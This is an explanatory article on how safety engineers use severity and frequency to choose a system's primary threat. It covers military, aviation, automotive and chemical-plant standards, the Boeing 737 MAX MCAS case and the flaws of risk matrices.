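# Severity as a design input: deciding which failure a safety system should mainly guard against

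## The basic ideas: hazard, severity, frequency and the primary threat

In safety engineering, severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Engineers use severity together with an estimate of how often the harm will happen to decide what a safety system has to withstand. A safety system is any arrangement of equipment, rules and people that prevents or limits harm, such as a sea dike, the shutdown rods of a reactor, the lock on a bank's back door or the encryption on a hospital's records. No safety system works equally well against every failure, so somebody has to decide which one it should mainly guard against, and much of the design follows from that decision.

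Weapons designers, reactor engineers and computer security specialists have all had to make this decision. Each group describes it in its own terms, which overlap and sometimes conflict.

### Hazards, threats and failure modes

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for how military programmes look for dangers in new equipment, similarly defines it as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event and so to death, injury or damage. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software that uses machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot is in a hazardous condition even if it finishes its round without hitting anyone. An accident also requires something else, such as a person stepping out of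 a doorway.

Risk is different from hazard. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean as an example of a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one. The paper expresses this as a rough equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, which also shows that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

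"Threat" causes the most trouble of these terms because organisations define it differently. In the 2022 edition of its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves it for a person or group with the motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it much more broadly in computer security, for any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation. A leaking pipe above a server room is a threat under NIST's definition but not under the IAEA's. Comparing a burglar with a clumsy operator requires the broad sense, in which a threat is anything that could cause harm, including a person who intends it.

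A failure mode is a way a system can fail. An electric lock has at least two, since it can fail open or fail shut, and each can harm different people. Some failures stay hidden. The IAEA counts a component as failed from the moment it can no longer do its job, whether or not anyone needs it at the time, so a backup pump can have failed months before a test or an emergency reveals it.

### Severity, frequency and expected loss

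Severity covers more than deaths. The Department of Defense also includes injury, illness, damage to equipment or the environment, and loss of money, so grading severity means comparing different kinds of harm. Frequency is how often a harmful event is expected, usually per year or per hour of operation.

A logbook can give the frequency of common events, but it has no entries for events that have never happened. Here Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability, and much later argument depends on that distinction. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, which anyone can in principle measure, and "probability" for a number that expresses a state of confidence. To give that number a fixed meaning, they imagined a blindfolded person drawing from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They assigned 0.632 to the confidence that person should have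 of drawing number 632 or lower. The same person can then use 0.632 to express confidence in something that will happen only once, such as a particular horse winning tomorrow.

A lack of data is therefore no reason to avoid probability. When data are short, Kaplan and Garrick wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." The probability also depends on what the person estimating it knows. They recalled a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Had someone asked him whether reaching in was risky, he would have said of course not. A designer's estimate for a threat that has never occurred also depends on what the designer knows, and one piece of news can change it overnight.

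For rare events, the expected number per year is nearly equal to the probability of at least one in that year. An event expected 0.01 times a year has about a 1% chance of happening in any given year, which is why engineers switch freely between "per year" and "per cent".

Expected loss joins frequency to severity. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook of the Dutch technical university, has the usual form for a single scenario,

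$$E(d_i) = p_i \cdot d_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the event per year and $d_i$ is the damage, so that the answer comes out in euros per year. Over a longer time one adds up the years, and the length of that time has to be stated, because a threat can be absent in some years and present in others. Kaplan and Garrick disliked treating this product as the whole of risk, since it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, "clearly not the same thing at all". Their own definition keeps the parts separate.

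### The three questions

On their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens.

The answers make a table. Each row holds a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the complete set of rows:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Without the column of probabilities, the table is a list of hazards. With it, an analyst can sort the rows from the mildest damage to the worst and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. The result is a curve that gives, for any level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Kaplan and Garrick argued, correctly, that reducing the curve to its average loses information, but a designer with one budget must at some point use the curve to make a decision.

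American nuclear regulators still work with the three questions. Analysts can go through the scenarios to find weak points and judge where best to spend resources on them, according to Bartel (2016), *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The history also gives examples of how hard it was to answer the questions together. In 1953 the head of statistics for General Electric at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium for weapons, proposed calculating the probability of a reactor disaster from the chain of small malfunctions that would lead to it. Within eight months the company saw that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and the statisticians did not know the reactors while the engineers did not know the statistics. In 1957 a government study known as WASH-740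 estimated that a worst-case accident at a civilian plant would have alarmingly severe consequences. Nobody had a method for estimating a realistic probability of such an accident, so the study gave little guidance on how much to spend on preventing one.

Critics of reactor risk studies objected, in Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, that the list of possible scenarios is endless, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed but rejected the conclusion that reactors should not be built, because the list for any alternative is also incomplete. They proposed adding a row labelled "other" and asking what probability to assign it, given that nothing in it has happened so far. This is a reasonable step for an analyst. It is less useful to a designer, who can leave some margin for the unknown but can't specify a defence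 against a scenario nobody has described.

### The design basis and the primary threat

Designers therefore choose which events a system must withstand, and this set is called the design basis. In the IAEA's definition, designers take these events explicitly into account, and the facility must withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "design-basis accident" for one such event, a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing what it needs to keep the public safe.

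Early reactor designers used their judgement to decide which events were "credible" enough to design for. Their list included loss of power from outside the plant, as Bartel recounts. They left out meteor strikes, which were possible but not, in their view, credible. The equivalent for attackers is the design basis threat, which specifies the numbers, skills and equipment of the attackers a system must defeat. If that threat is four people with rifles, a guard force that can stop them has met its requirement, even though a fifth attacker is easy to imagine.

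A design basis may include dozens of events, but usually one of them determines the main design choices, such as the thickness of the wall, the number of keys or the layout of the control room. This event is the primary threat, which some writers call the load-bearing threat. Designers then fit protection against the other events around those choices, though perhaps less protection than those events would get in a system built around them.

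### Why designers have to choose

Part of the reason is that money and attention are limited. The Department of Defense defines system safety as the work of reaching acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost", which implies that there isn't enough money to deal with every hazard. A team can also analyse, test and rehearse only so many scenarios before the system has to go into service.

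More money would not settle the matter, because defences interfere with each other. According to the same standard, measures optimised for one discipline may create hazards in another. Sometimes a defence even worsens the failure it is meant to guard against. *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, of a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make a burst less frequent but potentially more severe, because the pressure inside may be much higher when the tank does burst, making the explosion more violent. A tank with thinner walls may be safer if it has a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets too high.

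An electric lock on an ordinary door presents a simple conflict between protecting against fire and protecting against burglary. Suppose the lock controls passage in both directions and the power fails. If the door unlocks, people inside can escape a fire, but thieves can walk in. If it stays locked, thieves can't get in, but the people inside can't get out. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure*, an article in the locksmiths' magazine Locksmith Ledger, explains that the trade calls products that unlock when they lose power "fail safe" and products that lock "fail secure". Neither type is best against both fire and burglary, so whoever orders the lock has to decide which hazard comes first.

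Real doors are often better than this because hardware makers have separated getting out from getting in. Most products let people out freely whether they are fail safe or fail secure, so the choice affects only who can get in. Fail secure is much more common for these locks, according to iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), a guide from a website on door hardware and building codes. Where the electric lock does affect the way out, the model codes typically require it to release on a fire alarm, a power failure or both, which takes the choice away from the owner and puts escape from fire ahead of security.

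iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure when and where* (2012) gives two reasons not to make every lock fail safe. First, a building that unlocks at every power cut puts its occupants in danger, since a breach of security can hurt people as well as property. Second, a fire door must let people out but also stay latched while the fire burns, so an electric strike on such a door (the powered catch in the frame) has to be fail secure. The right choice therefore varies from door to door, and whoever makes it has to know what each door is for. Doors are also an easy case, because the way in and the way out can have separate mechanisms. In many other systems, competing safety requirements can't be separated so easily.

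### An encrypted archive

The figures in this example are invented. An organisation is setting up an encrypted archive that is to run for 30 years. It will use the first version for 3 years, that version's service period, and then replace it. The designers are considering three threats. One unit of loss is the loss from a single operator error.

| Threat | What happens | How often, or how likely | Loss each time |
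|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operator error | A member of staff makes a mistake in running the archive | 4 a year | 1 |
| B. Break-in | An intruder gets into the archive | 0.1 a year | 200 |
| C. Broken encryption | New methods break the encryption and expose everything | No chance for 10 years, then 5% a year until it happens | 5,000 |

Threats A and B can recur for as long as the archive runs, but Threat C can happen only once, because it leaves nothing more to expose. The organisation could check the figure of 4 operator errors a year against its own records within months, whereas the 5% for Threat C, broken encryption, is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, a measure of somebody's confidence about methods that do not exist yet.

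The threats also call for different designs. To guard against operator error, the designers would want simple procedures, spare copies and several people with the authority to restore a lost file. To guard against a break-in, they would want few copies and very few people with access. Neither approach helps much against new ways of breaking the encryption, so for that threat they would work on making the encryption stronger or easy to replace.

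Operator error is the most frequent of the three, at forty times the rate of break-ins. Broken encryption is the most severe, with a loss 25 times that of a break-in and 5,000 times that of an operator's mistake. Designers would build the first version around operator error if they considered only frequency, and around broken encryption if they considered only severity. Multiplying frequency by severity might lead them to a different choice, and so might the fact that the first version will be out of use seven years before the encryption can be broken.

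## How severity is graded and turned into design requirements

Engineers who build weapons, aircraft and cars grade harms by severity before they multiply severity by probability. The grade determines how rare a failure must be, how many separate parts must break before it can happen, or how thoroughly the developers must check their work. Severity alone can therefore shape a design before anyone has a good estimate of how often the threat will occur.

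### Military equipment

The Department of Defense's standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could have any one of the effects listed for that category.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible damage | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible damage | $1 million to under $10 million |
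| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible damage | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal damage | Under $100,000 |

These thresholds come from the 2012 text. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes a first set of amendments, and more may follow. In their presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, Pentagon engineering officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend revising the standard or replacing it with one from outside government.

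Any scale with steps gives some odd results near its thresholds. A hazard that puts two people in hospital for a month is marginal if both recover fully, but critical if it puts a third person in hospital too. A fire that destroys $12 million of equipment in an empty hangar gets the same grade as one that kills a mechanic.

The programme's engineers then judge how likely the accident is, on a scale from "frequent" to "improbable" (generally less than one in a million), and look up the pair of ratings in a grid called a risk matrix. The department also ranks defences by how well they work. The best is a design or material that removes the hazard. If that isn't feasible, engineers should change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe, and failing that, add a device that interrupts it. Warning devices come next, and signs, procedures, training and protective clothing come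 last. Severity affects the design directly because programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

Suppose a loading crane can trap an operator's hand. If the worst result is a bruise, a painted line and gloves might be enough. If the crane can crush the operator, the designers have to change the machine or fit something that stops it. A programme cannot record the hazard as eliminated just because it has trained its operators well. The severity grade determines both the kind and the amount of defence the crane gets, so a severe but unlikely hazard can dominate the design.

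### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attaches a number to each grade of severity. Its circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers how to show that an airliner's systems comply with the regulations, has five grades. Manufacturers apply them to a "failure condition", meaning the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. They therefore grade a broken pump by what the aircraft and crew can still do without it.

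| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
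| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity from minor divides the allowed rate by 100, which keeps expected loss roughly level. At their maximum allowed rates, a hazardous condition that kills one passenger would cause one death per 10 million flight hours, and a catastrophic condition that kills 200 people would cause two. The FAA's scale therefore gives much the same result as multiplying frequency by severity, although the FAA has not done that calculation.

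The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. According to the FAA, the British aviation authority in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a joint limit proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion hours.

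The assumed number of conditions therefore matters a great deal. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years (90 million hours in all), a single condition at its limit would occur 0.09 times on average. This fits the FAA's description of "extremely improbable" as something nobody expects in the whole life of the type. If a hundred conditions were at their limits, the fleet would have nine catastrophes on average. The FAA does not treat these limits as targets for accident rates. It has kept them because the aircraft designed with them, together with its other rules, have had an acceptable record in service.

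The most important of the other rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. They must also count any set of failures that they cannot show to be independent as a single failure. For example, two computers that share a power supply do not give two layers of protection against its loss. The FAA allows exceptions where any experienced person would conclude that a failure would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for an exception.

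Hidden failures need arithmetic as well. Suppose a catastrophe requires the loss of both a main part and its backup, and the backup can fail without anyone noticing. If the chance that it has already failed is 1 in 1,000, then the main part may fail no more than once in a million flight hours:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

If the main part fails ten times as often, the chance that the backup has already failed must fall to 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer can achieve that with automatic monitoring, which the FAA prefers, or by having mechanics inspect the backup more often. For a backup that fails once in 100,000 hours, a limit of 1 in 1,000 means a check every 100 hours, so the severity of a crash helps determine the maintenance schedule.

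### Cars

Car makers combine severity with two other ratings under ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles. It adapts IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. The current edition of the part that covers hazard analysis, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, dates from 2018. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has marked that part for revision, and in March 2026 ISO still listed another part of the next edition as a working draft.

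Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries or life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the part fails. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings give either a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

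A study from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) applies the method to lane-centring systems, which steer a car to keep it within its lane. In one case, the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided road, the driver has stopped paying attention, and the system fails to steer enough. The car leaves the road and hits something rigid. The occupants may well die, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in this situation, so exposure is E4. An inattentive driver is unlikely to recover, so controllability is C3, and the three ratings together give level D.

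Now suppose that a different fault causes an equally deadly crash that the driver is equally unable to prevent, but only in an uncommon situation, such as towing a trailer down an icy mountain pass. If the analysts rate exposure as E2, then S3, E2 and C3 give level B, even though the injuries are just as severe. NHTSA points out that a hazard with the highest severity can end up at level A or even QM because exposure is rarer or control is easier.

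NHTSA took its table from an earlier edition, but *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, a guide from the engineering software vendor Jama Software, has the same grid. When none of the three ratings is zero, the sum of their digits determines the grade. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. If each class stands for roughly a tenfold change, adding the digits is a crude way of multiplying, so car makers come fairly close to using expected loss.

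The weakness is that the severity scores are too close together. Light or moderate injuries are S1 and death is S3, so a difference of two exposure classes can offset the gap. An uncontrollable fault that causes light injuries in everyday driving (S1, E4, C3) therefore gets the same level B as the deadly crash on the mountain pass. A company that weighed deaths against minor injuries realistically would probably not treat the two cases alike.

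Controllability has a different weakness, which is that it depends on predicting how people will behave. NHTSA's analysts examined five hazards of lane centring across 48 driving scenarios and gave each hazard the highest level it reached in any of them. For systems that steer and control speed but still need the driver to watch the road, they rated insufficient steering as level B if the design keeps drivers engaged, but level D if drivers may have let their attention wander. One of the studies they cited found that a distracted driver begins to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while others suggested that attention takes some 10 seconds to return to the road. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in 10 seconds.

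### Chemical plants

In the process industries, engineers often start with the rate of harm they will tolerate and work backwards. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for a protective function, such as an automatic shutdown. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a trade press article, calls these levels one-dimensional because they involve only the probability that the function will fail. The levels below apply to a function that acts only when something has gone wrong.

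| Level | How often the function may fail when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

To find the level they need, engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis, in which they give credit for each independent safeguard already in place. The figures here are invented. A chemical reactor loses its cooling 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. An operator who hears an alarm can restore it, and a separate emergency system can cool the vessel. Each of these two layers fails one time in ten. An explosion would follow, without further protection, at a rate of

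$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.002 \text{ a year,}$$

or once in 500 years. If the explosion could kill several people, the company might tolerate 0.00001 a year. An automatic shutdown then has to close the gap:

$$\frac{0.00001}{0.002} = 0.005$$

The shutdown is allowed to fail 1 time in 200, which is level 2. If the vessel holds something less dangerous and the company tolerates a rate of 0.0001 a year, the shutdown is allowed to fail 1 time in 20, and level 1 is enough. Severity affects the calculation only through the tolerated rate, which somebody has to choose first.

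The calculation also depends on the layers being independent. Suppose the alarm and the emergency cooling use the same temperature sensor, and nearly all their failures are failures of that sensor. They then count as only one layer, so the explosion rate before shutdown is 0.02 a year. For the deadly case, the shutdown may fail only 1 time in 2,000, which is level 3. Overlooking the shared sensor changes the requirement as much as a tenfold change in the tolerated rate would.

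### The worst outcome or the average one

Most hazards have a range of outcomes. Suppose that of every hundred leaks from a valve, 98 hurt nobody and two kill a worker. The worst outcome is one death. The average is 0.02 deaths per leak, which looks much less alarming, although no single leak can have that outcome.

The Department of Defense grades a hazard by what it "could" result in, which favours the worst outcome. Taken literally, this puts almost every hazard in the top category, since even falls from step stools have killed people. Engineers therefore usually grade the worst *credible* outcome, but deciding what is credible requires judging probability, so the grade no longer measures severity alone.

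Aircraft manufacturers have to consider whatever might make a failure worse, such as bad weather or a long way to the nearest airport, but the FAA asks them to combine only the factors they expect to occur together. For cars, one method in ISO 26262, which NHTSA reproduces, bases the grade on the worst outcome that passes a probability threshold, rather than on the worst possible outcome or the average. An outcome counts as S3 if the chance of critical or unsurvivable injuries is more than 10%, so a crash with a 9% chance of killing somebody can be an S2.

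Average severity is useful for comparing total losses but bad for choosing a defence. For the valve, it would blend a rare death with many harmless leaks and could put the hazard in a category where a warning sign seems sufficient. Grading by the worst credible outcome avoids this if the analyst pairs that outcome with its own frequency. The valve leaks 0.1 times a year but causes a death only 0.002 times a year, so combining the severity of the death with the frequency of the leak overstates the danger fiftyfold. It is safest to give each outcome its own row and frequency, as Kaplan and Garrick did in their table of scenarios.

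### One death and a million

The top grade on each of these scales also has no upper limit. Under the military standard, an accident is catastrophic whether it kills one person or a million. For airliners the threshold is two deaths, so a business jet with two people aboard and an airliner with 500 must meet the same limit of one in a billion, although the airliner crash would kill 250 times as many people.

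The encrypted archive has the same problem. Suppose one unit of loss is worth $100,000. On the military scale, an operator's mistake is then marginal, while a break-in (a $20 million loss) and broken encryption (a $500 million loss) are both catastrophic. If the defences against these last two threats conflict, the designers cannot use the grade to decide which should be primary.

A top severity category with no upper limit causes few problems when the product itself limits the damage, as the number of seats does in an airliner or a car. It works badly for harms without such a limit, such as a pandemic, where the difference between a thousand deaths and a billion may matter most to the decision.

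### Rates too low to test

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test one system for that long. If a system fails at a constant rate, engineers need about three billion hours of running without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion hours, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. Even a thousand copies running day and night would take more than 340 years to reach that total, and engineers would have to restart the test after every change to the design.

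Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this case for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the failure probabilities could give a chance of two failing together that meets the target, but this calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and Butler and Finelli argued that proving independence precisely enough would take as much testing as showing directly that the software meets the target.

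Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a period of faultless running should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another, and the program then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further $t$ hours is

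$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. After 10,000 hours, its chance of working for a billion more is about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, including the quality of the developers' methods and the record of their earlier programs, could strengthen confidence somewhat but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

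The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list every state the system can be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. It relies instead on design rules such as the ban on catastrophic single failures. It also expects what it calls development assurance, a planned process of checking that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The checking must be more rigorous when the possible effect of an error is worse. The FAA reserves the numerical limits for causes that engineers can control statistically, and a calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

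This approach suits hardware, because a manufacturer can measure how often a pump fails, fit two, and check that they do not share a weakness. It is less satisfying for software, because the FAA gives no figure for how much a more rigorous process reduces the failure rate. The best evidence that the approach works is the substantial record of aircraft in service, but that record accumulates only after people have flown in them. The approach also depends heavily on the original grade. If a manufacturer underestimates severity, the limit on the failure rate is looser, the checking is lighter, and the ban on single failures may not apply.

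### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made a mistake of this kind with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the 737 MAX's flight control software. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the nose appeared too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

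In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had graded the severity of an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing rated it as major for normal flight. Its engineers assumed that pilots would quickly recognise that the stabiliser was moving, pull back on the control column, and use the column's switches to bring the stabiliser back. If the movement continued, the pilots would follow a standard drill and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the activation or the other warnings that the same reading would set off.

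According to the FAA, the probability limits for each grade have not changed since the 1970s, so a major failure condition could occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet that flew a million hours a year could have had ten unwanted activations a year and still met that limit. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS was acceptable under the major grade. If Boeing had graded the activation as catastrophic, the dependence on one sensor would have ruled out the design without any need to calculate a probability.

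On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The same reading made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong from all these signals, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that the FAA have Boeing reassess such failures, taking into account all the alerts they cause.

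A severity grade applies to a particular design, and Boeing changed the design of MCAS during development. It extended the system to lower speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser further. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect these changes, and that the documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

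Authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could act. Congress passed an aircraft certification law that year and, as the law instructed, the FAA's 2024 circular emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. A manufacturer that counts on the crew to prevent harm must now verify that the aircraft will alert them, that they will recognise the alert, and that they can reasonably act in time. It should also consider what happens if they act late or not at all. The FAA still does not think it feasible to assign a probability to crew error, so the severity grade still depends on someone's judgement of what pilots will do.

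NHTSA's analysts had the same difficulty with lane centring, so they graded the hazard once for an attentive driver and once for an inattentive one. If Boeing had done the same for crews that responded at once and crews that did not, and had designed for the worse case, the first version of MCAS could not have depended on a single sensor.

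## Ranking threats by how often they occur and how much damage they do

Severity grades left two of the encrypted archive's three threats tied, because a break-in and broken encryption both fall in the top military category. To separate them, the designers have to consider how often each occurs. They can rank the threats by expected loss, look them up on a risk matrix, or score each failure from 1 to 10 on several scales and multiply the scores. The matrix and the multiplied scores often give a different ranking from expected loss, and sometimes the reverse one, though many people treat them as quicker ways to get the same ranking.

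### Expected loss

| Threat | Frequency now, per year | Loss each time | Expected loss now, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operator error | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B. Break-in | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |
| C. Broken encryption | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

Break-ins lead on neither frequency nor severity, but they come first by expected loss, at five times the figure for operator error.

The designers don't need exact numbers to reach this result. If break-ins happened once in 50 years instead of once in ten, their expected loss would be 4 a year, the same as for operator error. The estimated break-in rate can therefore be up to five times too high before the order changes. This margin matters because no organisation can confirm a rate of once in ten years from a few years of its own records.

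Those records could even mislead the organisation. Over three years the expected loss from break-ins is 60, but the chance of no break-in is $e^{-0.3}$, or about 74%. In that case the organisation would have lost about 12 units to operator error and nothing to break-ins, and its managers might well conclude that they had guarded against the wrong threat. Expected loss is an average over many possible histories, and the organisation lives through only one of them. The problem is worse when a few enormous events account for most of the loss.

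An expected-loss ranking also needs to state which year it applies to. In the eleventh year, when the encryption first becomes breakable, the expected loss from broken encryption rises from zero to 250 (5% of 5,000), more than twelve times the expected loss from break-ins.

### Risk matrices

Each cell of a risk matrix, the grid that military engineers use, has a priority, usually shown by a colour from green (low) through yellow to red (high). An analyst can read off a hazard's priority without assigning any numbers. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a safety study of electric air taxis, calls matrices the most widely used risk management tools.

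In the best-known criticism of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. The matrix ranks hazards in the same cell equally, however much they differ, and may rank hazards in different cells in the wrong order.

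One of Cox's examples, which Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through, compares two fuel leaks using an older edition of the US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably belong in the highest frequency class. A spill of one ounce is negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating, while a 10-pound spill is at least marginal, so the second gets a high one. Over a week, however, the first leak loses

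$$1 \text{ oz} \times 5 \times 24 \times 7 = 840 \text{ oz} = 52.5 \text{ pounds,}$$

more than five times as much as the leak with the higher rating.

The small leak is rated low because the analyst counted each ounce as a separate event. Counting a week of leaking as one event would have made the same fuel a single spill of 52.5 pounds, which would probably have had the higher rating, even though the expected loss is 52.5 pounds a week either way. In some places, damage may not grow in proportion to the amount spilled, since ten pounds at once might reach a stream while an ounce at a time might evaporate. But the matrix contains no information about evaporation, so this doesn't explain the low rating.

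### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

Cox also proved that a matrix can do worse than chance. The proof needs only two classes on each side. Let frequency $f$ and severity $s$ each run from 0 to 1, with the line between "low" and "high" at 0.5. A hazard that is high on both scales gets a high rating, one that is low on both gets a low rating, and a mixture gets a medium one. Now suppose that the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones, so that

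$$f = 0.75 - s \quad \text{and} \quad \text{risk} = s(0.75 - s).$$

A hazard gets a low rating only if neither number is above 0.5, which means that $s$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Its risk is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 at either end of that range and about 0.141 in the middle, at 0.375. Every other hazard has one number above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so it gets a medium rating, but its risk is always below 0.125. No hazard gets a high rating, because its two numbers would have to add up to more than 1.

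| Severity | Frequency | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one. A manager who dealt with the medium risks first would misjudge every pair of one medium and one low risk, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Any total between 0.5 and 1 has the same effect as 0.75. This is because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, and the matrix puts risks whose two numbers are nearly equal in the low cell.

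The archive's designers could easily make this mistake. Suppose they set the frequency threshold at once a year and the severity threshold at a loss of 500. Operator error, which is frequent but mild, and broken encryption, which is severe but currently impossible, both rate as medium. Break-ins fall below both thresholds and rate as low, although they have the largest expected loss of the three. If the designers lower the severity threshold to 100, all three threats rate as medium and the matrix can't rank them.

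Severe hazards are often rarer than minor ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expected this pattern in many, if not most, settings where people use a risk matrix, because organisations have already worked to make the worst harms rare.

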